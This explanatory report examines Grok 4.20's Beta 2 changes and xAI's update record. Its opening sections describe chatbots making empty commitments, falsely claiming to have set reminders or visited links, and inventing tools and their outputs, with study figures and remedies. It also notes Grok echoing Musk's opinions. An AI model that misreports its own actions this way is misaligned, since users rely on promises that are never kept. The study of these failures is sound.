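Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning, and it agrees to send one at 9 am. To do so, the chatbot needs a way to contact the user and a scheduler, a tool that starts the model again at a set time. Without a scheduler, the model will not run again until the user's next message, so the reminder will not arrive at 9 am and the user may miss the payment.

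Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. They distinguish it from a false action claim, in which the model reports that it has already set the reminder. In another kind of failure, the model has a scheduler and promises the reminder but never uses it. The user sees a similar reassuring answer in each case. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations, has a similar category called "Missing Tool", for answers that offer to take, or claim to have taken, an action that no available tool can perform.

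These errors also occur in real conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes cases in which a model confirmed that it had set a reminder, invented the output of a program, or claimed to have visited a link. Some users objected, while others carried on without comment.

To measure how common the problem is, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, later deliveries, calls from staff and similar services. They tested four fairly small models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, on these requests. The models had no tools in one condition and only basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator, in another. In the remaining conditions, they also had a scheduler, a long-term memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. An automated checker compared each answer with what the model could actually do.

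With no tools and no information about their situation, the models failed in 45.9 percent of their answers, making an empty commitment in 37.2 percent and a false action claim in 8.7 percent. They failed most often, 82 percent of the time, when asked to remember something for a later conversation. Basic tools reduced the overall failure rate to 32.8 percent, and adding a scheduler reduced it to 14.8 percent. Even then, the models did not always use the scheduler. They made no attempt to use a tool for 7.6 percent of the promises that needed one, excluding replies in which the model was still asking for details such as the time.

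The exact rates depend on the requests and the checker. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and the failure rate was 26.2 percent on requests taken from real commands to voice assistants. The checker also flagged some answers that human reviewers considered acceptable. Corrected for this, the main figure would still be at least 31.5 percent.

OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of its answers without tools, and made no false action claims in 5,860 answers across all conditions. It usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. The difference is large, but the checker also used GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model graded its own answers. Tang and colleagues did not test Grok. Grok's failure rate in March 2026 could have been closer to GPT-6.1 Sol's than to the small models', but finding out would require a separate test.

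### Prompt fixes and training fixes

The easiest remedy is to put the missing facts in the system prompt. A chatbot without tools might be told that it runs only when the user writes, has no memory of earlier conversations and cannot contact anyone. Tang and colleagues tested this on the four small models. They also tried a stricter prompt that told the model never to promise a later action unless it had scheduled it. Their last method used the checker to find false promises in finished answers and had the model rewrite those answers before the user saw them.

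| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in mistaken refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts in the prompt | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Strict rules in the prompt | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

In a mistaken refusal, the model declines a request it could have carried out, in effect denying an ability it has. The strict rules worked well when the model had no tools. When it had a scheduler, they prevented some false promises but also made it turn down reminders it could have set. Checking and rewriting gave the best results in both conditions but added a step to every answer. This method could not make the model set a reminder; it only replaced a false promise with a statement that no reminder was coming.

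Prompts can be far less effective on a model trained toward the opposite behavior. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that a model could answer only with a particular tool, such as one for the current time in a named village. They based the requests on 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. The model failed if it invented the tool and its output instead of admitting that it could not answer.

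A small Qwen model failed on 34.8 percent of these requests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason step by step before using tools. It improved at tasks with working tools, but its failure rate when tools were missing rose to 90.2 percent. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4 percent. Training on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also increased the number of invented tools.

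A loss of instruction following does not fully explain this. The model's score fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, a test of constraints that a program can check, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in one request. Instruction following and honesty about tools can therefore change separately, so progress on the first item in xAI's release note would not guarantee progress on the second.

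Yin and colleagues first added a line to the system prompt that forbade the model to use any tool it did not have, but the failure rate fell only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. They then tried direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers to the same request to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs covered both directions of capability hallucination. When the tool was missing, the preferred answer admitted this and the rejected one invented a result. When the tool was available, the preferred answer used it and the rejected one made an excuse. This training reduced the failure rate to 55.8 percent, but the model's score on tasks with working tools also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

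The two studies used different models and requests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The results probably differ partly because Yin and colleagues had just trained their model to use tools at every opportunity, and a single sentence did little to undo that. Their prompt also contained only a prohibition, whereas Tang and colleagues told their models what they could and could not do. A prompt fix is still worth trying first, but a strongly trained habit may need more training to change.

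Training can also backfire in a chatbot that changes every week. If xAI trained Grok to say that it cannot send reminders and then added a reminder tool, Grok might keep saying that it cannot send them. It makes more sense to train the model to rely on the list of tools in its prompt, and to keep that list current in each app.

xAI later adapted a model to one particular set of tools. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company wrote that it had trained that model to "natively understand" the software around Grok Bot, its AI assistant for carrying out tasks in other apps. It said that this made the model better at conversation and general office work. That was in September, more than six months after Beta 2, and it does not establish how xAI reduced capability hallucinations in March.

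### The fall from 12 to 4.2 percent

Some websites give a precise figure for how much Grok 4.20 reduces hallucinations, but the figure belongs to an earlier model. Build Fast with AI says cross-checking among the four agents cuts the rate from about 12 percent to 4.2 percent. Puter's *Grok 4.20 Beta* describes a 65 percent reduction compared with Grok 4.1.

These numbers come from a test xAI published with Grok 4.1 in November 2025, more than three months before Beta 2. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* reports that the rate fell from 12.09 to 4.22 percent, and VentureBeat identifies Grok 4 Fast as the model with the higher rate. xAI's announcement of Grok 4.1 describes the same comparison, in which both models had web search and answered without a separate reasoning stage. The test did not include Grok 4.20, so the result doesn't measure what its four agents contribute.

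A fall from 12.09 to 4.22 percent is a 65 percent reduction, which explains Puter's figure. But 4.22 percent was Grok 4.1's rate, and Puter treats Grok 4.1 as the starting point. A 65 percent reduction from there would give Grok 4.20 a rate of about 1.5 percent.

The test also measured a different kind of error from the one in the Beta 2 note. xAI took a sample of real questions from people looking for information and calculated the percentage of claims in each answer that contained an error. It then averaged these percentages, so each answer counted equally, however many claims it made. The company Artificial Analysis later tested Grok 4.20 itself for factual hallucinations using a different measure, as The Decoder reported. Neither test would necessarily catch a capability hallucination. For example, a chatbot could give every tax deadline correctly and still promise to send a reminder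 it can't send.

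## Beta 2: equations, image search and multiple images

The other three changes in Beta 2 concern equations and images. A language model outputs text, and other software turns parts of that text into a displayed formula, an image search or a row of images. A visible fault may therefore come from either the model or the other software.

### From the model's text to an equation

LaTeX is a typesetting system that scientists have used since the 1980s. It represents formulas with ordinary keyboard characters, so the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², becomes `$E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$`. The dollar signs, called delimiters, mark where the formula begins and ends. The command `\frac` makes a fraction from the contents of the next two pairs of braces, and `^2` makes the raised 2.

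Chat apps usually send the model's answer first to a parser for Markdown, a simple notation in which asterisks make words bold and hash signs make headings. The parser finds maths delimiters and passes the text between them to a maths renderer, such as KaTeX or MathJax. The renderer works out the size and position of each symbol, and the browser or phone then draws the result. Chat apps rarely run the whole LaTeX system, and these renderers support only part of it, so a command that works in a scientist's paper may fail in a chat.

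A single missing character can stop the process:

```
Broken:    $E = \frac{1}{2mv^2$
Repaired:  $E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$
```

The broken string never closes the brace before the 2, so the renderer cannot find the end of the fraction and shows an error message or the raw code.

An app could try to repair this automatically by adding the missing brace at the end, which gives `$E = \frac{1}{2mv^2}$`. This displays properly, but the mass and speed are now under the fraction line. For an object of 2 kilograms moving at 3 metres per second, the correct formula gives 9 joules and the faulty one gives about 0.03. Anyone would notice the original markup error, but many readers would miss this mathematical one. The renderer wouldn't catch it either, because it checks only whether it can draw the formula.

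### Delimiters, prices and unfinished equations

LaTeX has several kinds of delimiter for formulas. Single dollar signs usually enclose a formula within a sentence, and double dollar signs enclose one on its own line. Some people instead use `\(` and `\)` within a sentence, and `\[` and `\]` for a separate line. A model's training text includes all of these, and its output may mix them, for example by opening a formula with `\(` and closing it with a dollar sign. The parser then finds no matching delimiter, so it may leave the formula as code, or continue to the next dollar sign and treat the sentence in between as mathematics.

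Correct delimiters can also fail if the parser handles ordinary Markdown before it looks for equations. In Markdown, a backslash before a punctuation mark makes the mark appear literally, so the parser reduces `\(v^2\)` to `(v^2)` and the renderer never receives the equation. A double backslash starts a new row in a LaTeX matrix, but the parser may reduce it to a single one, which runs the rows together. In both cases the model has written valid LaTeX, so fixing the app would be more direct than retraining the model.

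Prices cause the opposite problem. In the sentence `Tickets cost $20 and dinner costs $30`, a parser that simply pairs dollar signs will treat "20 and dinner costs" as a formula. Maths renderers ignore ordinary spaces, so the reader sees something like "Tickets cost 20anddinnercosts30", partly in italics.

A common safeguard is to treat a dollar sign as the end of a formula only if there is no space before it and no digit after it. This prevents the error in the tickets and dinner example, but `US$20 or 30 A$` would still be read as a formula. The model can avoid the ambiguity by putting a backslash before the dollar sign in a price or by writing "20 dollars".

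Timing also matters because chat apps usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. The app may have received only part of a formula, such as `$E = \frac{1}{2`. Sending this to the renderer briefly displays an error, while treating it as plain text shows the reader code that later turns into an equation. The app can instead hold back a formula until its closing delimiter arrives, but it then needs a rule for when to stop waiting, because a dollar sign in a price has no closing delimiter and the model may reach its maximum answer length partway through a formula.

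### What xAI may have changed for LaTeX

BASENOR titles this item "Scientific Text Quality (LaTeX)" and describes it as a change in how Grok parses and renders LaTeX. LatestLY also reports improved rendering. But "text quality" could equally refer to what the model writes, and neither article shows how an equation looked before and after the update.

The faults in prices, delimiters and timing suggest different fixes. Only the app can control how an unfinished equation is displayed. A line in the system prompt could make the model use one kind of delimiter throughout. If the model still drops braces despite such instructions, it may need further training. During post-training, a program could run each answer through a renderer and reward those that produce no errors, although it would also fully reward the faulty energy formula, which renders without errors. Correcting the mathematics itself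 would require a better model or a calculating tool.

xAI had already used prompts to control LaTeX. An unofficial copy in Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) instructs the model to close every LaTeX environment, a block with its own start and end commands, when it writes a whole document. Mintlify's *Grok 4.1 Beta*, an unofficial summary, lists an instruction to use LaTeX syntax for mathematical expressions. The summary puts Grok 4.1's release about a year too early, so it isn't a very careful source.

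No official prompt is available for Beta 2. xAI publishes some of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but that collection was last updated on 18 November 2025, according to SpaceXAI's page there. DiarioBitcoin, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency news site, includes an unofficial copy of the Beta 2 prompt, dated 4 March 2026, in its article *Así reconstruyeron el prompt del sistema de Grok 4.20 beta 2* (2026). The copy contains no instruction about LaTeX.

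If that copy is complete, xAI probably improved LaTeX by changing the model's weights or the app. But the copy mentions a component for displaying citations and doesn't list it among the available components, so either some text is missing or xAI left in a reference to a component it had removed.

### How a model comes to search for images

To search for images, a model needs access to a search tool. The system prompt describes each available tool and the information it requires. The model then predicts text as usual, and the most likely continuation may be the first words of an answer or a request to run a tool, written in a fixed format.

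According to the March copy, Grok's tool was `search_images`. A request contains a description of the picture, such as "red panda eating bamboo", and optionally the number of images, which is three by default and ten at most. The app recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, and the model then continues writing.

Whether a model searches therefore depends on how probable a tool request is compared with an ordinary answer. Training changes that probability through the weights, and the tool's description changes it through the prompt. But the app determines whether a search is possible at all. For example, OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* warns that asking for a search in the prompt has no effect if the developer has left out the tool.

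The description in the March copy tells Grok to search only when three "factors are met":

- whether the user explicitly asks for images
- whether the subject is something that people can usefully see
- whether the request suggests a need for visual context

These instructions could lead to inconsistent behaviour. If Grok needs all three factors, it should not search when someone asks what a red panda looks like without mentioning pictures. If one is enough, it could search in response to almost any question about an animal, a place or a recipe. The description also rules out image searches for abstract concepts but allows them for concepts and mathematics where pictures add value, so Grok could reasonably search or not search when asked to explain Pythagoras' theorem.

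A model can be right to search for an image and still show an unsuitable one. A search for "jaguar" may return cars when the user wanted the animal. The March copy describes the results as titles and web addresses, and lists a separate tool for looking at an image. A model that picks a result by its title alone could show a mislabelled photograph.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a search trigger works. Precision is the share of searches that were needed, and recall is the share of needed searches that took place:

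precision = needed searches made ÷ all searches made

recall = needed searches made ÷ all requests that needed a search

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests need images. A loose trigger and a strict one might perform as follows:

| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Searches made | 120 | 80 |
| Needed searches made | 80 | 70 |
| Needless searches | 40 | 10 |
| Missed searches | 20 | 30 |
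| Precision | 67% | 88% |
| Recall | 80% | 70% |

The strict trigger has much better precision. It avoids 30 needless searches, but ten more people don't get a picture they needed, so it is an improvement unless a missed search is more than three times as bad as a needless one. A user can usually recover from a missed search by sending another message to ask for a picture. A needless search slows the answer and may clutter it with photographs.

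The percentage of correct decisions would be a poor substitute for these measures, because only one request in ten needs images. A chatbot that never searched for them would be right in 90 percent of cases, close to the 94 percent for the loose trigger and 96 percent for the strict one.

Precision also depends on how many requests need images. If only 20 in 1,000 did, and the strict trigger still caught 70 percent of these and fired at the same rate on the rest, it would make about 14 needed searches and 11 needless ones. Its precision would fall from 88 to 56 percent without any change to the chatbot.

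Recall takes more work to measure than precision. Staff can review needless searches in the developer's records, but missed searches aren't recorded, so someone has to look for them among all the answers without images. With the strict trigger, there are 30 misses to find among 920 requests.

BASENOR takes "precision" in xAI's release note to cover both needless and missed searches. That fits the everyday meaning of the word, but in the technical sense precision covers only needless searches. xAI's note does not define the word, so precision in the technical sense could have improved even if Grok now missed more requests that needed pictures.

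### Adjusting the search trigger

xAI could change the trigger in the prompt by rewriting the tool's description. It had used this method on another kind of search in July 2025. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. The programmer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog that xAI responded by "tweaking" its prompts. The new text included an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, and another to avoid searching in such cases.

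Unofficial prompt copies make a similar fix less likely for Beta 2. The copy from 4 March has the same three factors, word for word, as a copy of a Grok 4 prompt that the GitHub user pre63 (2025) last changed on 9 December 2025. If both copies are accurate, xAI did not improve the trigger by rewriting that rule. It could have trained the model on examples of necessary and unnecessary searches, or added software that withholds the tool from some requests.

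Leaked System Prompts' later *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026), dated 27 April, replaces the three factors with a shorter rule. The model should search for images when they add value and the request involves people, places, objects or news, but not for abstract concepts. This removes the doubt about how many factors Grok needs, though the model must still judge when an image "adds value".

According to the March copy, Grok 4.20's four agents all receive the same prompt and tools, so each could start its own image search. This makes a needless search more likely, but the user will see the pictures only if the lead agent includes them in the final answer.

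### How several images reach the screen

In the March copy, Grok writes a tag to display a picture it has found. The tag is a short piece of code that names a component called `render_searched_image` and gives the picture's identifier, and the app replaces it with the picture. If Grok writes several tags in a row, the app shows the pictures in a carousel that the user can swipe through. Each picture has to pass through five steps and can go missing at any of them.

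| Step | What can go wrong | Where to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns a list of pictures | It finds two when the model asked for three | Search software |
| The model writes a tag for each picture | It leaves one out or gets an identifier wrong | Prompt or weights |
| The app matches each identifier to a picture | It fails to recognise a tag, or has lost the search results | App |
| The app loads the picture | The website has deleted the file or blocks other sites from using it | App, for example by keeping a copy |
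| The app arranges the pictures | One covers another, or the carousel shows only the first | App |

The more pictures an answer needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be missing, just as a request with more constraints is more likely to have one missed. If each picture independently appears 97 percent of the time, an answer with three pictures will be complete 91 percent of the time, and one with ten will be complete only 74 percent of the time.

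User reports about other chat apps show some of these faults. In *Consider this sort of query to AI*, a post on the feedback forum of the search company Kagi, a user asked for lists with a name and photo of each item. One model included the photos in its answer but they did not display, and another model left them out. The user saw no photos in either case, but only the first problem was one to fix in the app's display code.

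Grok could have difficulty with the same request for a different reason. The March copy of its system prompt forbids images in tables, in lists or at the end of an answer, which rules out a table of ten birds with a photo in each row. Grok could put the photos between paragraphs instead, but it might also drop them.

*Help on Image redering on n8n chat window* describes a chatbot, built with the automation tool n8n, that displayed the first five product pictures but failed to load the next five. The model had written both batches in the same format, so the app is more likely to be at fault than the model. In *JSON Leakage When Generating Text + Image in Same Response*, a user of Google's Gemini estimated that 75 to 80 percent of requests for a picture with a description produced the raw code of the tool request instead of the picture. This could happen because the model wrote the request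 in the wrong place or because the app did not recognise it.

In July 2025, Willison reported an apparent display bug in Grok's interface, which failed to handle XML tags correctly. XML is a common format for marking parts of a text, and Mintlify says Grok 4.1's display components also use it.

xAI's change in Beta 2 may also have covered pictures that Grok creates. BASENOR and LatestLY both mention generated images in their accounts of this item. For these, the March copy has Grok write a description instead of an identifier, and the app sends it to Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. A picture may then be missing because the generator failed or refused the description. Grok can also display charts that it has drawn by running code, but only in five file formats. A chart in SVG, a format common on the web, is not among them.

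One change in the prompt copies could have made image displays more reliable. In December, the model had to supply both an identifier and a caption for each picture it had found. By 4 March it no longer had to supply the caption, so it had one less thing to get wrong. xAI could have made this change at any time in those three months, so it may be unrelated to Beta 2, and we can't tell from the release note.

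### The image-search option for developers

On 27 May 2026, twelve weeks after Beta 2, xAI added image search to its API, which developers use to run Grok in their own software. xAI's *Release Notes* for developers record the addition but have no entry for Beta 2.

The option is called `enable_image_search`, and xAI's *Web Search* documents how it works. When a developer turns it on, Grok can search for pictures and include them in its answer as Markdown, in the form `![alt](url)`, where `alt` is a short description and `url` is the picture's web address. The developer's app then has to load and display the picture. The model writes out the full address, which can be more than a hundred characters long, and a single wrong character may stop the picture from loading.

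The pictures themselves also go into the model's context, so Grok can use their contents when it writes the answer. xAI distinguishes this from `enable_image_understanding`, which lets Grok inspect pictures it finds while reading web pages but does not make it search for images.

Developers can use the API to find out why a picture is missing. xAI's SDK records each successful image search. If there is no record, the model did not search or the search failed. If there is a record but no image URL in the answer, the model left the picture out. If the answer includes the URL but the picture doesn't appear, the fault is in the URL, the website or the developer's app.

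xAI's own example shows why it is worth checking the answer as well as the screen. The request is for images of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, on its launch pad. The sample answer promises "several high-quality images" but contains the address of only one. xAI may have shortened the example for the page. If a real answer looked like this, though, an app that displayed every image it received would still show one picture, and the fix would have to be in the model or its prompt.

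## The updates that followed, set against the weekly promise

Under Musk's promise, the first update was due by 24 February, a week after the beta opened. No known release note covers that week. xAI released Beta 2 on 3 March, and its five-item note is the only list of improvements the company is known to have published for Grok 4.20.

### The record from February to April

xAI's release notes for developers are the firmest source for this period, but they cover only the API. Dates for the app come mainly from posts on X that BASENOR reported. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Heavy Is Here* (2026) covers the second day of the beta, BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026) covers the first half of March, and BASENOR's *Grok 4.3 Beta Is Live* (2026) covers the arrival of the next model. The shop normally dates the post it relies on, so its dates are more dependable than its explanations. It does make mistakes,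 though. On 18 March, BASENOR still listed API access as "coming soon", eight days after xAI had recorded it as live.

On 30 April, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Grok 4.3 with a version of Grok 4.20 labelled "0309 v2", which suggests that xAI had revised the developers' model at least once.

| Date (2026) | What changed | Kind of change | Notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
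| 17 February | xAI opened the public beta | New model | Musk's post, without technical details | BASENOR |
| 18 February | Grok 4.20 Heavy joined the beta | New mode with more agents | Musk's post | BASENOR |
| 3 March | Beta 2 | Five changes to the model, the software around it, or both | Yes, five items | BASENOR |
| 4 March | Users could set up as many as four custom agents | New feature | None known; Musk announced it on 8 March | BASENOR |
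| 10 March | Developers got access through the API | Availability | One line, listing no improvements | xAI |
| 19 March | xAI advertised four-agent answers to paying subscribers worldwide | Availability | Post by the Grok account | LatestLY |
| Unknown, by 30 April | A second developers' version, "0309 v2" | Probably the model | None known | Artificial Analysis |
| 14 April | Google Cloud released the model to its customers | Availability | Product page | Google Cloud |
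| 17 April | Grok 4.3 opened as an early beta | New model | Musk promised them | BASENOR |

Three of these rows list changes in availability, which brought Grok 4.20 to more people but did not necessarily improve it for existing users.

The custom agents did change the product by letting users give each agent its own personality and subject. But xAI also cut the maximum length of custom instructions from 12,000 characters to 4,000, which made the product worse for users whose instructions exceeded the new limit. BASENOR called the cut a deliberate way to keep the agents focused, but didn't cite xAI.

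### Two dates for Grok 4.20 Heavy

xAI sold Heavy, the 16-agent version of Grok 4.20, as part of a $300 monthly plan. BASENOR dated Heavy's public beta to 18 February in one article, then wrote on 19 March that Musk had "just announced" it.

The February date is correct. OKX's *Trending topics*, a cryptocurrency exchange page that a web archive stored on 19 February, includes a post by a user who had been testing Heavy "for the last few hours" and who named its agents. Musk also discussed Heavy's speed on 12 March, a week before its supposed launch. His 19 March post, which LatestLY reproduced, contained only the words "Try Grok 4.20 Heavy" and a link, and advertised something that subscribers could already use.

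### Beta 3

In his post of 12 March, Musk called Heavy Beta 2 "extremely fast for deep analysis" and promised that Beta 3 would bring "many fixes and functionality gains". He gave no date. BASENOR took the promise to apply specifically to Heavy.

There is no known record of a Beta 3 release, either for Heavy or for the standard model. Doolpa gives 19 March as the official release date of Grok 4.20 and counts two public betas before it. Doolpa is unreliable on how the model works, but its count agrees with the rest of the record. xAI may have stopped numbering its betas and put the planned fixes into the March release or "0309 v2", or it may have moved the work to a later model. According to BASENOR, Musk said on 17 March that xAI would be training three Grok models at once by the end of that week.

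### What "every week" could mean

If Musk meant a new numbered beta every week, xAI fell far short. Eight weekly deadlines passed between the start of the beta and the arrival of Grok 4.3 on 17 April, so users should have had Beta 9 by 14 April, but they had only Beta 2. Even if the promise lapsed when the beta ended, around 18 March, xAI had met only one of four deadlines by then.

Musk did not promise numbered betas, however, so any improvement in a given week could count. The record is better on this looser reading. The table has a dated entry in five of the nine weeks from 17 February up to Grok 4.3. The weeks beginning on 24 February, 24 March, 31 March and 7 April have none, though the undated "0309 v2" could belong to one of them.

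Five out of nine is a generous count because it includes the launch and the weeks in which xAI or Google merely offered the model to new customers. Only two of the weeks brought a documented change for people already using the beta in the app. In the first week, subscribers to the most expensive plan got Heavy, and in the third week, everyone got Beta 2 and custom agents. Only the third week has release notes that list improvements.

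Most of the documented changes came in the first month. But according to BASENOR, Musk wrote on 18 March that major upgrades were still arriving every week. For the next three and a half weeks, the table lists only an advertisement for the four agents on 19 March.

### Weeks without notes

xAI may have changed the model even in weeks when it published no notes. It had made unannounced changes before, during the silent rollout of Grok 4.1.

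xAI's notes for developers also have large gaps. They contain no entry for Grok 4.3, although Artificial Analysis reported that xAI had launched it on 30 April and charged 37.5 percent less for input than for Grok 4.20. An omission like that can't mean that nothing happened. The same list does record that the documentation website gained a dark mode in January 2025.

A lack of release notes is strong evidence that the updates stopped only if xAI usually publishes notes when it changes something. If xAI updated Grok every week and published notes for nine updates in ten, the chance that four particular weeks would all lack notes would be 1 in 10,000. If it published notes for only one update in five, the chance would be 41 percent. The gaps in xAI's lists make the second case more realistic.

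Musk could know about updates that outsiders could not see, so his statement of 18 March carries some weight. But he had an interest in describing the pace favourably, and the reports of his post mention no specific upgrade. Without release notes, users could not check whether Grok improved every week. The lack of notes also suggests that xAI did not keep its promise to publish them, unless it posted them somewhere that nobody preserved.

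On 17 April, Musk repeated the promise for Grok 4.3 and extended it to improvements almost every day, with release notes as the work progressed. BASENOR welcomed the notes as a new commitment, but Musk had made the same one for Grok 4.20 two months earlier. The article also puts xAI's usual pace at about two meaningful updates a week, without giving a source. It is hard to see how anyone could have counted them, since the article says elsewhere that users had no official list of changes.

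### "An order of magnitude" by the end of the beta

Musk forecast that Grok 4.20 would be ten times as intelligent and fast as Grok 4 by the end of the public beta. Mordi wrote that the beta was expected to end in mid-March, while BASENOR wrote mid-to-late March and added that xAI planned to publish official benchmarks then.

The beta had no clear end date. BASENOR described Musk's 9 March post calling the model "hilarious" as the full public announcement, then reported on 18 March that he had confirmed the release. Doolpa gave the date as 19 March. Any of these dates could be used to check the forecast, provided that someone tested the model against Grok 4 at about that time.

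Speed is the easier half to check. BASENOR lists an output speed of 232.5 tokens per second for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, which would be a tenfold gain only if Grok 4 produced about 23 tokens per second. Even then, the comparison would be unfair because Grok 4 reasons before it answers. A proper test would give both models the same questions and measure how long each took to finish a correct answer.

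"Smarter" has to be measured in terms of a test. Multiplying a test score by ten usually makes no sense, because Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and ten times that is 254 percent. Dividing the number of errors by ten is possible in principle. Grok 4 got 74.6 percent of the questions wrong, so a model with a tenth as many errors would score about 92.5 percent.

A contest between the two models offers another definition. The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, converts results into points. If one model leads another by d points, the odds that it wins a comparison are:

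odds = 10^(d ÷ 400)

A 400-point lead therefore means ten wins for every loss, or a 91 percent win rate, which is a reasonable interpretation of "an order of magnitude" better.

The result can depend heavily on the test. Grok 4.3 scored 321 points higher than Grok 4.20 on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare models on tasks resembling real work. That gap corresponds to odds of about 6.3 to 1, most of the way to an order of magnitude by this definition. On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, Grok 4.3 led by only 4 points, 53 to 49. Someone choosing the test afterwards could describe the same release as a leap or a small step, so the forecast would have had to name its test in advance to be checkable.

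No known result shows Grok 4.20 beating Grok 4 tenfold by any of these definitions. xAI's developer note of 10 March gives no figures. *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), the gu-log blog's summary of Artificial Analysis's first results, appeared on 13 March. Its headline calls the model cheap and honest, "But Still Not Top of the Class". That ranking compares Grok 4.20 with its rivals, not with Grok 4, so it cannot refute the forecast. Still, it is an odd result for a model supposedly ten times smarter than Grok 4, which was competitive eight months earlier.

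### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7

After Grok 4.20, the dated record becomes mainly one of new models.

| Model | Date (2026) | Days since the previous entry | What changed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, public beta | 17 February | – | – |
| Grok 4.3, early beta | 17 April | 59 | No details in the launch reports |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 82 | A model with 1.5 trillion weights, given further training on data from Cursor |
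| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 35 | A longer period of further training than Grok 4.5 had |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 40 | A new, larger base model and longer reinforcement learning |

The gaps are not quite comparable, because the first two dates mark betas. Grok 4.5 came 69 days after the launch of Grok 4.3 that Artificial Analysis reported on 30 April. Releases came faster in the summer, but the shortest gap was still five weeks.

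These releases also had a different purpose from the February beta. Axios reported that the company was presenting Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and carrying out tasks than as a chatbot for the public. When the company announced Grok 4.6 and 4.7, it offered them through Cursor, its own coding tool Grok Build, and the API, and did not mention the ordinary chatbot. A new model for programmers in August is therefore weak evidence that someone chatting with Grok on a phone got improvements that month.

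On 28 June, while Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, Musk made another promise about the pace of releases. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that he expected to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. Training from scratch means starting from random weights, which takes far more computing power than adjusting an existing model.

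The company released a model in each of the next three months, but not all of them were new in this sense. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes that model as building on Grok 4.5. The company used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, filtered out faulty ones with other models, and then applied reinforcement learning. This is a larger version of the post-training that could produce weekly updates. It raised the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 56 to 61, so a substantial gain evidently did not require starting from scratch.

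Grok 4.7 did have a new base model, so it and Grok 4.5 are the only models from July to September that could count towards the promise. xAI made no general release of a new text model in October or November.

### The forecast for Grok 4.7

At the start of September, Musk announced that Grok 4.7 would be out in ten days. *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, put the release at about 12 September. The model arrived nine days after that, a much shorter delay than Grok 4.20's.

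Musk also predicted that Grok 4.7 would outperform Grok 4.6 in every respect and surpass all existing models. He acknowledged that Anthropic might soon release something better, but said he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 at real engineering work.

The company's own results support the first forecast. In its announcement of Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI reported that the model scored higher than Grok 4.6 on all seven tests used to compare them. Part of the margin comes from the settings, because on most tests Grok 4.7 ran at "xhigh" effort and Grok 4.6 at "high".

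The second forecast failed on the same table:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0, coding | 46.3% | 41.7% | **51.8%** |
| DeepSWE v1.1, software engineering | 71.0% | **72.7%** | 70.0% |
| EEBench, electrical engineering | **64.0%** | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1, office work | 1,657 | 1,487 | **1,678** |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long computer tasks | 38.0% | 37.3% | **57.9%** |
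| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, legal work | **19.6%** | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional, clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 60.5% | **62.1%** |

Grok 4.7 came first on two of the seven tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in August, beat it on software engineering and clinical reasoning. Musk had allowed for improved models from Anthropic, which might include Fable 5.1, but that exception doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim about engineering work was closer to the truth than the claim about all models, because Grok 4.7 had a large lead in electrical engineering and the software result was close.

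Grok was cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50. For many buyers the lower price would outweigh a few points on a test, but Musk's forecast was about performance.

### Grok 4.8 in December 2026

Grok 4.8 had no general release by 6 December 2026, 76 days after Grok 4.7. Schock (2026) reports in *Grok 4.8*, an AI-assisted article on a German technology site, that Musk described the model in September as having 2.5 trillion parameters, or weights.

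On 10 November, Musk said that the model had completed its first broad training run and entered reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) gives part of his explanation for the long development. The company had replaced JAX and SGLang, existing software for training and running models, with its own systems written in C and C++, and had extensively revised the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Musk said that test scores were rising but that the model did not yet impress him.

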